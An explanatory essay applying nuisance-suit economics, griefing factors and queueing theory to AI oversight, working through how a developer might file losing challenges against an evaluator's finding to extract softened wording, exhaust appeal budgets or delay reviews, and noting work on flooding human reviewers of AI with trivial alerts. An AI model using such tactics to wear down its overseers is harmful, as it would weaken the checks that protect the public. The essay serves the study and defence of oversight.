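# Nuisance attacks on AI oversight: how forcing a costly defence can pay, and what deters it

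## What counts as a nuisance attack on AI oversight?

AI oversight means checking AI systems and the companies that build and use them, and stepping in when something is wrong. Auditors, regulators, complaints staff and human reviewers do most of it. Almost all of them have to respond when someone objects to their findings or decisions, which takes money and time. In a nuisance attack, someone exploits that duty by filing a challenge even though they expect to lose, because answering it costs the overseer more than filing it costs them. Lawyers call the same tactic a nuisance suit, and economists have modelled it since the early 1980s.

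In a hypothetical case, an AI evaluator publishes a finding that a model is unsafe. The model's developer can file a formal challenge, which suspends the finding unless the evaluator answers it. Filing costs the developer $2,000, while answering costs the evaluator $40,000 in staff time, experts and lawyers. Taking the challenge to a hearing would cost the developer another $30,000, with a 2% chance of winning. The outcome is worth $500,000 to each side.

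So a developer can spend $2,000 on a challenge and make the evaluator spend $40,000 answering it. If the evaluator doesn't answer, the default rule (the rule that determines who wins when a challenge goes unanswered) suspends the finding, which costs the evaluator $500,000. The evaluator therefore answers, but the developer doesn't have to pursue the challenge any further.

The economics behind this case is established, but its application to AI oversight is mostly inference. Nobody appears to have published a nuisance-suit model of an AI audit or an AI complaints process, and most of the evidence comes from similar institutions, such as courts, public complaints bodies and blockchain dispute systems. Even for lawsuits, the theory is better developed than the empirical evidence. Rasmusen (1996) ended the survey *Nuisance Suits* by asking for empirical work on how large the problem is and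 which of the many plausible explanations are most common in practice.

### The definition and its neighbours

Rasmusen defines a nuisance suit as one with a low probability of success, which the plaintiff brings while knowing that this probability would not justify the costs if the whole process were over instantly. Write F for the cost of filing, c for the further cost of a hearing, p for the chance of winning and D for the amount at stake. The suit is a nuisance suit when

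pD < F + c.

In the running example, pD is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, and F + c is $32,000, so a developer that pursued its challenge to the end would expect to lose $22,000. The word "instantly" excludes the value of delay from this calculation. A developer may gain a great deal from three more months of sales while the finding is suspended, but its challenge still meets the definition because the expected gain from winning is less than the cost of the challenge.

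A challenge is a nuisance if its chance of success is below 6.4%, the point at which the expected award just covers the $32,000. At 10%, the developer would lose nine times out of ten but still come out $18,000 ahead on average, so its challenge is a long shot rather than a nuisance. Rasmusen's example of a long shot is a man who sued a Californian telephone company because its booth was hard to get out of when a drunk driver came at him across a parking lot. The state's supreme court upheld his right to a jury trial. Rasmusen suspects that such suits may be most of what the public has in mind when it complains about nuisance suits.

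Whether a filing counts as a nuisance also depends on the rules, since one that is hopeless in one jurisdiction may win in another. This is hard to judge in AI oversight, where the rules are still undeveloped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading developers, acknowledges that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria exists. A developer that disputes an evaluator's method today might have a 2% or a 30% chance of winning, and neither side could say which with much confidence.

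A nuisance attack is a challenge that would not be worth making for its chance of winning alone, and is made because answering it burdens the defender, meaning whoever must answer to keep the oversight working. Anyone who files a challenge is a challenger, but only a challenger who files for nuisance value is an attacker. This definition excludes people who sincerely misjudge their own case, though Rasmusen counts them as a source of nuisance suits and calls theirs the "empty-head, pure-heart" suit. The definition is hard to apply because an overseer can estimate the odds from the file but can usually only guess at the motive.

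Oversight needs honest challenges, including ones that fail. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a review process in which one AI system audits another's scientific work, and a finding that blocks the work may go back to the auditor once for a second reading. The process allows this because the auditor can raise false alarms as well as miss faults, and obeying a false alarm without challenge harms the science just as a missed fault does. Institutions under challenge also have an interest in keeping critics out. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) documents how organisations restrict who may contest their AI systems, and where. For example, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply to it because it is based in New York, but a court rejected the argument. An overseer that could dismiss its critics as nuisances would have another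 way to keep them out.

A nuisance attack on AI oversight is meant to make the overseer spend resources on defence, and the attacker doesn't need a favourable verdict to benefit. Someone who bribes a reviewer or falsifies the logs has a different aim, because they want the verdict and would be content for the reviewer to reach it with little effort.

A heavy load does not prove that anyone is attacking. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI use. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and a few were organised hostile campaigns, including mass challenges to voter rolls. Flooding, a surge of submissions that strains a reviewer, can do as much damage as an attack even when nobody intends harm. Penalties for bad faith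 do not reduce sincere complaints, so the right remedy depends on whether the surge is an attack.

Some attacks only run up a computing bill. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, covers attempts to raise a victim's costs by sending its AI service many queries, or a few very demanding ones. The victim doesn't have to answer them and can throttle the traffic without causing any finding to lapse. In *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, from the same catalogue, an adversary triggers large numbers of false detections, or of minor agent actions that need human approval, to waste people's time. This is closer to a nuisance attack because it uses up a reviewer's attention, though it involves no formal challenge.

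### Where AI oversight has to answer someone

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone might attack human oversight, whereas most earlier research asked whether oversight works. The group, largely from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats oversight as an attack surface made up of the AI system, the people who watch it and the channel between them. The paper holds that oversight is effective only if reviewers understand what the system is doing, are able to intervene, keep control of their own actions and have the right intentions. It matches eleven kinds of attack to these four requirements. For example, bribery corrupts reviewers' intentions, and a denial-of-service attack, which swamps a network with requests, stops them from intervening while the AI system keeps running.

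In the paper's closest example to a nuisance attack, an attacker who has tampered with a model's training data may be able to make the oversight interface produce streams of trivial notifications and confirmation requests, which tire the reviewers and make errors more likely. Ditz and colleagues base this on cybersecurity practice and do not report an incident or an experiment. None of their eleven attacks is a properly filed objection. The developer in the running example uses a procedure that the rules provide, without breaking into any system or corrupting anyone. Filtering out malicious traffic, one of the paper's defences against denial of service, would not stop a filing from a party entitled to file.

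Procedures that oblige somebody to answer exist, or are on the way, in at least five parts of AI oversight.

| Process | Who has to answer | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit findings | The evaluator or an appeal panel | Rereading evidence, repeating tests, writing a reply |
| Vulnerability and incident reports | Security staff or software maintainers | Trying to reproduce the fault |
| Complaints and appeals | A regulator or complaints desk | Reading the file and giving a reasoned decision |
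| Disputes over a market's outcome | Honest participants in the market | Putting up money, evidence or votes for the right answer |
| AI decisions that need human review | The reviewer on duty | Looking at each alert or request |

Audit findings are the newest of these and the closest to the running example. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Some developers have started without being required to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was beginning to get employee-like access to the company, and that METR would publish the results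 of its risk assessments.

What evaluators may publish is already disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over it, out of concern for trade secrets. A month earlier, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), had asked for robust protections against interference from the companies under evaluation. Bargaining over the terms of publication shows that developers care enough about published findings to contest them, but it is not a nuisance attack, and trade secrets are a real concern.

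Procedures for companies to contest a finding are still mostly proposals. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company raise reasoned disputes over the final findings, and would send technical disagreements to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. A reserve fund would pay the panel, so the evaluator under challenge would bear less of the cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes structured opportunities to object, with arbitration or something similar for disagreements that persist, provided the process does not significantly delay or obstruct the audit.

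*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes furthest on the default rule. In its scheme, an auditor questions the people responsible for a piece of AI research to check that they understand it, and a failure pauses any release that depends on the work. The team or its managers may appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. In the running example, by contrast, a challenge suspends the finding unless the evaluator answers. Keeping the restrictions in force removes most of the reward for delay, but answering an appeal takes just as much work, since the board would typically call contributors and auditors to a further meeting and might order a new audit by a separate team. The suspension rule in the running example is therefore a pessimistic assumption, and some of the attacker's gains depend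 on it.

### What the attacker gets for the money

An attacker who expects to lose must hope to gain in some other way, and there are five possible ways. The defender may make a concession, such as softer wording or a dropped audit, to save the cost of answering. Repeated challenges may exhaust the defender's budget, since ten filings would cost the developer $20,000 and the evaluator $400,000. A developer whose model stays on sale during the challenge may gain more from the delay than it spends on the filing fee. Other evaluators may see what happened and decide to leave that developer alone. Finally, staff who are busy with the challenge are not examining anything else, which helps an attacker with something else to hide.

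The cost ratio is a separate measure of how much damage each dollar of an attack does. It is the amount the defender must spend divided by the amount the attacker spends. In the running example, that is $40,000 divided by $2,000, or 20.

The measure comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly. Their designers have to assume that some participants are hostile. In *Discouragement Attacks*, Buterin (2018) gave a mechanism a "griefing factor" of N if an attacker can sacrifice $1 to make the other participants lose $N. (Griefing is video-game slang for spoiling other people's play without gaining by it.) He had in mind attackers who cut other participants' earnings, even at some cost to themselves, in order to drive them out. In a simple scheme where missing signatures reduce everybody's reward, he found that an attacker with half the network has a griefing factor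 between 2 and 3.

Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019) expressed the idea as a fraction in *PREStO*, a framework for comparing blockchain designs. When one participant deviates from the default strategy while everyone else follows it, the fraction is the change in the victim's payoff divided by the change in the deviator's. If the developer's default is not to file, filing lowers the evaluator's payoff by $40,000 and the developer's by $2,000, which gives 20 again.

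The measure is useful because a designer can calculate it from the payoffs inside the system, without knowing what outside reward an attacker hopes for, as the mathematical study *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* points out. The lower the factor, the larger that reward must be to make an attack worthwhile. At a ratio of 20, the filing is worthwhile for anyone who values a dollar of the evaluator's loss at more than five cents, while at a ratio of 1 that threshold rises to a dollar.

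The cost ratio is narrower than the griefing factor because it counts only what the two sides spend. Suppose the evaluator gives in to the challenge, and the concession is worth $10,000 to the developer, who therefore makes a profit. The griefing factor is then infinite, by Buterin's convention for attacks that cost the attacker nothing on balance. The cost ratio is still 20, the same ratio the evaluator faced when it decided whether to answer.

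The ratio also depends on when the challenger stops. If the same $40,000 covered the evaluator's costs through the hearing, a developer that also continued through the hearing would have spent $32,000, and the ratio would fall to 1.25. Nearly all the imbalance arises at the filing stage, where it favours a challenger who files and then drops the challenge.

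## How can a challenge that would lose still extract a concession?

A developer that spends $2,000 to file its challenge and then drops it has cost the evaluator $40,000 but has gained nothing yet. It gains if the evaluator concedes something to avoid the work of answering. The evaluator may concede even though it knows that the developer has a 2% chance of winning and would not pay $30,000 for a hearing. The economics of lawsuits offers several explanations, and the simplest depends on which side has to spend money first.

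### Spending first or losing by default

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) describes a dispute that begins when a plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim and demands a settlement, meaning anything the defendant concedes to end the case. The defendant can settle, ignore the claim and lose $1,000 by default, or reject the demand and spend $200 preparing a defence. If the defendant does prepare a defence, the plaintiff either withdraws or spends another $100 on a trial, with a 1% chance of winning the $1,000. Both sides know these figures, and each pays its own costs whatever the outcome.

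We can solve such a game by working back from the last move. At the trial stage, the plaintiff would have to pay $100 for an expected award of $10, and so would withdraw. The defendant can therefore foresee that a defence would end the case, but defending would cost $200 and ignoring the claim would cost $1,000. Paying any demand up to $200 costs the defendant no more than either alternative. The plaintiff can foresee this too, and so pays $25 to file, demands $200 and makes a profit of $175.

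The defendant knows that the plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant fought it, but settles anyway because a defence would cost at least as much as the settlement.

The general result uses the symbols from the definition of a nuisance suit (F for the cost of filing, c for the further cost of a hearing, p for the chance of winning and D for the amount at stake), with B added for the defender's cost of answering. If pD is less than c, the challenger would not go on to a hearing. It still files whenever

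F < min(B, D),

and it receives a settlement of min(B, D), the smaller of the defence cost and the stake. The stake matters because a defendant would sooner lose by default than pay more than the claim is worth. With only $50 at stake, the defendant in the original example would pay no more than $50.

In the running example, answering the challenge costs $40,000, so the evaluator would concede up to that amount, and the developer could gain $38,000 after its filing fee. This ceiling on the concession would be the same if the developer had no chance of winning instead of 2%. The odds begin to matter at 6%, where the expected award from the $500,000 stake reaches the $30,000 cost of a hearing. The developer would then be willing to go on, so the evaluator has to add its expected loss to its defence cost, and the ceiling jumps to $70,000.

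These figures are the most a challenger could get, because the model lets the plaintiff name a price that the defendant can only accept or refuse. Bone points out in *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, a 1997 law review article, that both parties usually have some bargaining power. In Bone's example, filing costs $500, responding costs $1,000 and the claim is for $50,000. If the two sides evenly split the response cost saved by settling, the plaintiff gets $500, which only covers the filing cost. An even split in the running example would give the developer $20,000, or ten times its fee. With an even split, a nuisance filing is profitable whenever responding costs more than twice as much as filing.

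The same mechanism can help honest challengers. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 whose trial would cost $250. The claim is probably right, but the expected award of $210 would not cover that cost. This plaintiff can also collect up to $200, because the defendant faces the same choice as before. A small civil-society group with a sound complaint about an audit might need that pressure to get a hearing.

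### Why a high cost of defence is not enough

Rasmusen shows that an expensive defence is not enough to give a challenge nuisance value. Suppose the rules let the evaluator wait, so that it spends its $40,000 only if the developer goes to the hearing. A hearing would then cost the evaluator $50,000 on average, including its expected loss, and would leave the developer $20,000 worse off. One might expect the evaluator to settle for $15,000, which would split the savings from avoiding a hearing equally.

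The evaluator pays nothing. If it refuses to pay, the developer must either drop the challenge or lose $20,000 by going to a hearing, so it drops the challenge. A threat is credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Without a credible threat, the defender's costs don't matter, and the evaluator could refuse just as safely if a hearing would cost it $4 million.

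Rosenberg and Shavell's model survives this objection because their plaintiff never has to threaten a trial. The defendant must spend first or lose by default, which is enough pressure to produce a settlement. Their solution also excludes any plan that a party would not want to carry out later. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, criticises an earlier model by the economist I. P'ng for lacking this safeguard. In P'ng's model, the defendant settles out of fear of a trial despite knowing that the plaintiff would gain nothing from one.

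How far the model applies depends on how much a defender must spend before the challenger spends any more. Bone thinks the amount is small, since a defendant who knows the facts can file simple denials and leave the plaintiff to make the next move. For much the same reason, Bebchuk thinks the model is unlikely to explain all nuisance suits, though he accepts that it may explain some or even many. Rosenberg and Shavell were less optimistic that a defendant could respond at little expense. They argue that a skilled plaintiff can draft a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, and that the next chance to end the case early requires evidence, which is usually expensive to gather. They add that the model doesn't require a literal default rule, only that the challenger would probably win unless the defender spent a larger sum.

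The evaluator would concede no more than the cost of the cheapest answer that would keep its finding in force. If a one-page denial costing $1,000 were enough, that limit would fall from $40,000 to $1,000, and the developer would not pay $2,000 to file.

### When the threat to go on is believable

If the defender can wait, the challenger needs some other way to make a hearing seem likely. Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, list six ways a plaintiff with a losing suit can obtain a settlement. One is Rosenberg and Shavell's upfront defence costs. The others are private information, costs incurred in stages, news that arrives during the case, reputation, and certain fee arrangements between plaintiffs and their lawyers.

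Private information is the subject of Bebchuk's 1987 paper, whose published version appeared in 1988. The defendant in this model cannot tell whether the plaintiff would go to trial, and has to make one offer without knowing. A low offer saves money on plaintiffs who are bluffing, but some serious plaintiffs will refuse it and go to trial. The defendant therefore raises the offer, S, until

G(S) = (c + B) g(S),

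where G(S) is the share of plaintiffs who would accept S, and g(S) is the rate at which that share grows as the offer rises. B here is the defendant's cost of a trial, and nothing is due before then. The left side is the cost of offering one more dollar, which goes to everyone who would have settled anyway. The right side is the benefit, because each extra plaintiff who settles saves both sides' trial costs, and the defendant keeps the whole saving.

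If the evaluator regards every chance of the developer winning, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, and the two sides' hearing costs total $70,000, the formula puts the evaluator's best offer at $40,000. Every challenger with a chance of winning of up to 14% would accept it, including those below 6% who would have dropped the case without an offer. A hopeless challenge therefore yields $40,000, even though the evaluator could have waited instead of making an offer.

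Bluffing becomes less profitable as it becomes more common. Bluffers make up 6% of challengers in this example. If they made up 10%, with the rest still spread evenly over the higher odds, the best offer would fall to about $18,000, and above about 13% the evaluator would offer nothing. Higher hearing costs raise the offer. Bluffers also hurt serious challengers, who receive lower offers and end up at a hearing more often. Bone considers this harm to legitimate claims the most serious effect of frivolous litigation, worse than the cost of fighting frivolous suits.

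A defender may also be unsure whether the challenger is stubborn or spiteful enough to go to trial at a loss. In Rasmusen's account, every plaintiff can then pretend to be, and can demand the defendant's full loss from a trial multiplied by the probability the defendant assigns to this. The evaluator's full loss is $50,000, so if it sees a 4% chance that the developer would go on regardless, the developer can demand enough to recover the $2,000 filing fee.

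There is some experimental evidence that 4% is a low estimate. Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2022), in *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, had people play plaintiffs and defendants in a laboratory. Plaintiffs who could only lose money by going to trial dropped their cases three-quarters of the time, although the theory predicts that they always would. If a quarter of developers likewise refused to drop a losing challenge, a bluff would be worth up to $12,500 in the running example. A company with a legal department and a budget might well be more disciplined than laboratory participants, but it might also have more reasons to persist.

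One such reason is that the developer has already paid most of the cost. A suit that loses money as a whole can be worth finishing once the plaintiff has sunk most of the cost, and Rasmusen notes that a firm with salaried lawyers has paid much of its legal bill in advance, provided the lawyers have nothing else to do. In the running example, filing accounts for only $2,000 of the $32,000, so sunk costs hardly matter. But suppose $22,000 of the hearing cost is the time of lawyers and engineers who are already on the payroll and would otherwise be idle. The developer then has only $8,000 left to spend for an expected award of $10,000, so its threat is credible. Rasmusen makes a similar point about American independent prosecutors, who had no fixed budgets and so had little incentive to drop weak cases.

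A challenger may also continue for a while to learn something. Grundfest and Huang, in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, compare a losing suit to an out-of-the-money call option, which is a right to buy at more than the current market price. The option has value because the market price may rise. Suppose $5,000 of the developer's $30,000 pays for a look at the evaluator's test logs. There is one chance in ten that the logs contain a mistake that would raise the odds of winning to 20%, and otherwise they show that the challenge is hopeless. The average chance of winning is still 2%, but because the developer can stop after a bad result, the look is worth $7,500 (a tenth of the $75,000 it would expect to clear by continuing), which is more than the $5,000 it costs.

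The challenger's interests outside the case can have a similar effect. *Taking a Financial Position in Your Opponent in Litigation* (Choi and Spier, 2016) shows that a plaintiff who bets against the defendant's shares can make even a frivolous claim worth pursuing, and will then hold out for a larger settlement. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits without shares, but a challenger could use this tactic against a listed audit firm.

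A developer that expects to face many evaluators might accept a $20,000 loss at one hearing if the reputation it gained persuaded the next evaluator to concede $40,000. Rasmusen explains that even a very small chance that the challenger is irrational can support such a reputation, as long as more disputes lie ahead. Bone thinks this is rare among plaintiffs' lawyers, who would have to become publicly known for pursuing frivolous suits. A large developer might have less trouble, since it could present the same conduct as a policy of defending its products.

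### Costs that fall in stages

The most disputed explanation is that a challenger can make the threat to pursue a losing case credible by fighting it one step at a time. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) starts from the fact that parties usually pay for litigation over time. If a suit has an expected award of 60 and costs each side 100, the plaintiff would lose 40 by pursuing it to the end. The defendant could therefore safely refuse to settle if the whole cost fell due at once.

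Now suppose the cost is divided into ten stages of 10 each, and the two sides bargain with equal power before every stage. Before the last stage, the plaintiff can spend 10 to get 60, a gain of 50. The defendant would lose 70, the expected award of 60 plus its own cost of 10. They settle at the midpoint, 60. Before the ninth stage, each side would have to spend 10 to reach that settlement, so the plaintiff again stands to gain 50 and the defendant to lose 70, and they again settle for 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the defendant pays 60 before the first stage begins. The plaintiff gets the full expected award, even though it would have lost 40 by litigating to the end.

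Rasmusen likens this to an auction for a dollar in which the loser also pays, so each further bid looks sensible although the contest as a whole is ruinous. A companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk, 1996), shows that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt. Four equal stages would be enough in the running example, because the last would cost the developer $7,500 for an expected award of $10,000. With equal bargaining power, the evaluator would concede $15,000, the bargain that Rasmusen ruled out when the costs came in one piece.

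Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reply that this result depends on an unrealistic kind of bargaining. In Bebchuk's model, one side, chosen at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at each stage. In practice, a plaintiff who makes a demand has to wait for a response, and the defendant can respond with a counteroffer. Before the last stage of the ten-stage suit, the defendant can answer every demand by offering 50. The plaintiff could get no more than that by continuing, so the threat to continue gives the defendant no reason to pay 60.

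That small change undoes the whole chain. If the last settlement is 50, the plaintiff can expect only 40 from continuing one stage earlier, and so on back to the start.

| Stages left | Cost still to come for each side | Settlement with equal bargaining power | Settlement when the defendant can always counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
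| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

With six or more stages left, the plaintiff gains nothing by continuing and so never starts the case. Schwartz and Wickelgren call the plaintiff's position a treadmill because each dollar spent on the case raises the settlement by exactly one dollar.

Schwartz and Wickelgren's argument assumes that the defendant loses nothing by prolonging the talks. This is reasonable for a company that would rather pay damages later than now, but an AI evaluator may be in the opposite position. If a finding is suspended until the dispute ends, or if the model's release is a week away, each round of counter-offers hurts the evaluator and helps the developer. The evaluator might then concede more than the bare minimum to end the dispute. Schwartz and Wickelgren also don't claim to refute other explanations, including Rosenberg and Shavell's, in which a defender with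 a deadline to respond has to pay for a defence or settle, and the challenger doesn't need to threaten anything.

Bone doubts the staged theory in frivolous cases for a different reason. A defendant can often ask the court to end such a case before trial, and a plaintiff who expects this cannot credibly threaten to fight through every stage. Bone allows one exception, for a stage where only the defendant has to spend. If such a stage comes late enough and the two sides' costs are very unequal, the settlement can be large. In an AI audit dispute, a right to demand the evaluator's full test records might create such a stage.

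Schwartz and Wickelgren also found that staging can work for defendants. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the defendant has a defence that would cut it to 100 but cost each side 140. If the whole cost fell due at once, the defendant would have to spend 140 to save 100, so the plaintiff could ignore the threat. If the cost is split into two stages of 70, the defendant would willingly spend 70 in the second stage to save 100. The plaintiff would then have to spend 70 to collect 100, and so would settle for 30. The defendant is therefore willing to pay for the first stage. The plaintiff drops the claim worth 200, because getting through the first stage would cost 70 and lead to a settlement of only 30. Hubbard (2016), in *Sinking Costs to Force or Deter Settlement*, also finds sharp differences between what plaintiffs and defendants can achieve by sinking costs.

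This matters for AI oversight because a regulator that brings an enforcement case has to answer each of the company's weak defences to keep its case going. A company that could not profit by suing a regulator might still wear it down by raising a series of arguments that are expensive to answer.

Some of the disagreement is about whether these concessions are a problem. In *Can Suits with Negative Expected Value Really Be Profitable?*, Schwartz (2003) challenges the widespread belief that plaintiffs collect too much from unmeritorious claims, saying that nobody has justified it systematically. Schwartz and Wickelgren add that some socially valuable suits are profitable only if the plaintiff can capture part of the defendant's costs. This is a good reason not to treat every concession to a weak challenger as a loss, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to alter a correct finding.

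### What an AI evaluator could be pressed to give up

Nobody seems to have measured how evaluators respond to challenges of this kind, so applying these models to AI oversight is an inference. A challenge probably costs less to make than to answer. A developer can write in one paragraph that the test prompts were unrepresentative, and the evaluator may have to rerun the tests to show that they were representative. Rosenberg and Shavell mention a similar tactic in court, where a party hires an expert to assert facts that the other side will find hard to refute.

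The default rule is the weakest assumption. Under the scheme that Bodkin and colleagues propose, restrictions stay in force during an appeal, so a developer could not win just because nobody replied. The evaluator could wait, and the developer would need one of the other ways to make its threat believable. But if customers and regulators take the evaluator's silence as an admission, an unanswered challenge may succeed even though the finding formally stands, which would satisfy Rosenberg and Shavell's looser condition.

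Private information probably explains these concessions better in AI than in settled areas of law. While audit criteria remain unsettled, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a developer is bluffing or would take its challenge to a hearing. The developer also knows things about its own model that the evaluator does not. Bebchuk expects bluffs to succeed less often when rules make plaintiffs disclose information, and giving evaluators close access to a developer's systems might have the same effect.

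The models also assume that the defender bears the whole loss if it gives in. An evaluator usually bears only part of it, because most of the benefit of a correct safety finding goes to the public. Suppose the finding is worth $500,000 to society but only $10,000 to the evaluator, in reputation and future work. If defending it cost $40,000, the evaluator would let it lapse, and the developer would get everything it wanted for $2,000. Individual staff may have even less reason to defend the finding. Bone notes that company officers might settle frivolous suits that the company as a whole should fight, though he knew of no data on this. A project manager facing three months of extra work has a similar temptation.

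A developer would also be more likely to ask for softer wording, such as "unsafe in some settings" instead of "unsafe", than for money. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff receives what the defendant pays, but a change of wording might lose the evaluator $10,000 worth of credibility and be worth $200,000 to the developer in sales. The $40,000 ceiling limits what the evaluator is willing to lose, not what the developer can gain.

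The same feature can protect an evaluator. One whose income depends on its reputation for independence might count even a small retreat as a loss of more than $40,000. It would then lose less by answering the challenge, and the developer would get nothing. Wording is also hard to divide. Schwartz and Wickelgren's defendant can offer 50 when the plaintiff demands 60, but an evaluator may have no phrase between "unsafe" and "unsafe in some settings", so it may have to concede either too much or nothing.

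Rasmusen mentions many stories of government agencies that threaten to prosecute violations they know do not exist unless a firm changes its behaviour. There the agency makes the threat instead of the developer, but the concession is still a change of conduct, not a payment. These disputes never reach a court, so court reforms cannot prevent them. Rosenberg and Shavell's model also allows for a settlement before filing, which in the running example would be worth up to $38,000, the ceiling minus the filing fee that the developer saves. If an evaluator softens a draft after a letter from the developer's lawyers, no challenge is filed, so the concession would not appear in a count of filings.

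## What does an attacker gain when the defender never gives in?

If an evaluator never made concessions, a developer would gain nothing by filing a challenge just to extract one. But the evaluator would still spend $40,000 answering each challenge, and some attackers want to impose that expense or gain time while the evaluator answers. Rasmusen notes that a plaintiff can benefit from bringing a case whatever the verdict. A plaintiff with a grudge enjoys the defendant's trouble, and a public prosecutor may want the publicity from a sensational but weak case. Others want delay, which can postpone the cost of complying with a rule or, in land-use disputes, give a litigant time to lobby for a change in the law.

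These benefits can also restore the pressure to settle. If the delay before a hearing is worth $25,000 to the developer, and the developer expects to lose only $20,000 there, its threat to continue is credible. Even an evaluator that is able to wait then has a reason to offer a settlement.

### Exhausting the budget

Suppose the evaluator sets aside $400,000 a year for answering challenges. Ten filings use up that sum and cost the attacker $20,000. The attacker may gain little from those ten, but the evaluator cannot afford to answer an eleventh, so the finding it challenges lapses under the default rule. The attacker has paid $22,000 for an outcome worth $500,000.

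Honest challenges make the attack cheaper because they draw on the same budget. If they already use $320,000 in a normal year, two nuisance filings use up the rest and a third succeeds by default, so the attack costs $6,000 in total.

This arithmetic assumes that the evaluator must answer every challenge in full from a fixed fund. If ten challenges repeat one objection, the evaluator can reuse most of its first answer. A funder might also top up the budget in an emergency. An evaluator that expected the attack could save its money to defend its most important findings, but it would have to let the others lapse.

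Computer scientists studied this kind of exhaustion two decades ago and called it attrition. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", was a network in which about 80 libraries kept their own copies of online journals. Roughly every three months, each library's computer asked a sample of the others to compare copies, and repaired its own if a large majority disagreed with it. Because each comparison took computation, a hostile participant could keep requesting comparisons until the libraries had no capacity left to find real damage. In an earlier version, about 50 hostile machines could stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its files.

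In 2004, Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues proposed a new design in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*. Anyone requesting a comparison first had to prove they had done at least as much computing as the request would cause. Each library also limited how many requests it would consider and favoured participants that had helped it before. The researchers simulated two years of operation for 100 libraries facing an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited false identities.

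The attacker did the most damage for its effort by behaving like an honest member throughout. This raised the libraries' effort per successful check to about two and a half times its normal level, but the attacker had to put in slightly more effort than the libraries did. The cost ratio, meaning the libraries' effort divided by the attacker's, was therefore just under 1. (Giuli and colleagues use the term for the inverse.) The share of damaged copies rose only from about 5 to about 6 in 10,000.

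The archive survived partly because the libraries had enough spare computing power to handle the extra work. They could also ignore most requests from strangers, and in the simulation they dropped 90% of these at random. An appeals desk could protect its budget by doing the same, but it would deny most honest newcomers a hearing.

### Buying time

A challenge can cause delay long before the money runs out. Even a desk that can handle its average workload has a queue, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

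1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of cases the desk can handle in a week and λ is the number that arrive. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time, and go through a single queue in order. For a desk that can handle 50 cases a week, it gives these results.

| New cases per week | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 weeks |
| 40 | 0.1 weeks |
| 45 | 0.2 weeks |
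| 48 | 0.5 weeks |
| 49 | 1 week |
| 50 or more | Grows without limit |

An attacker that adds four cases a week to a desk already receiving 45 makes every case, honest ones included, take five times as long. At $2,000 per filing, this costs the attacker $8,000 a week. The same four filings would add only about half an hour of working time per case at a desk that receives 30 a week. An attacker can therefore cause delay most cheaply at an overseer that is already busy, and an overseer that cuts spare capacity to save money becomes easier to attack.

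When more than 50 cases arrive a week, the backlog keeps growing. If an attacker adds ten cases a week to the original 45 for ten weeks, the desk falls behind by about 50 cases. After the attack stops, the desk can clear only five extra cases a week, so it needs about ten more weeks to catch up.

The same thing can happen without an attacker if submissions keep growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review of AI output, shows that reviewers eventually fall behind if their workload grows at a compound rate while their capacity grows by a steady amount. One-off increases in capacity postpone this only a little. For example, if submissions grew by 10% a month, each doubling of a desk's capacity would delay the backlog by about seven months.

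*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a simulated cybersecurity centre could withstand a deliberate attempt to create a backlog. Its analysts could inspect 1,920 alerts an hour, and about 1,919 arrived. Software developed with the US Army Research Laboratory decided when to call in extra analysts, who could make up to 28,800 additional inspections over two weeks. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an attacker to send extra alerts at the most damaging times. The attacker could see the backlog and how many extra inspections the defender had left. It aimed to push the average time to investigate an alert above four hours, which the centre considered unacceptable.

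The attacker failed with a budget of 28,800 extra alerts, which equalled the defender's reserve. The average time never rose above three hours in any of 500 simulated runs. With 10% more alerts, the attacker kept the average time above four hours for 22% of the period.

The attacker also made the defender waste its reserve by sending alerts in batches of 30. The software could call in analysts only in blocks of 60 inspections, so these batches provoked a larger response than they needed. This kept the time above four hours for 12% of the period. After the researchers retrained the software against this attack, it let a somewhat longer backlog build up before calling for help. The researchers then found no other attack that worked.

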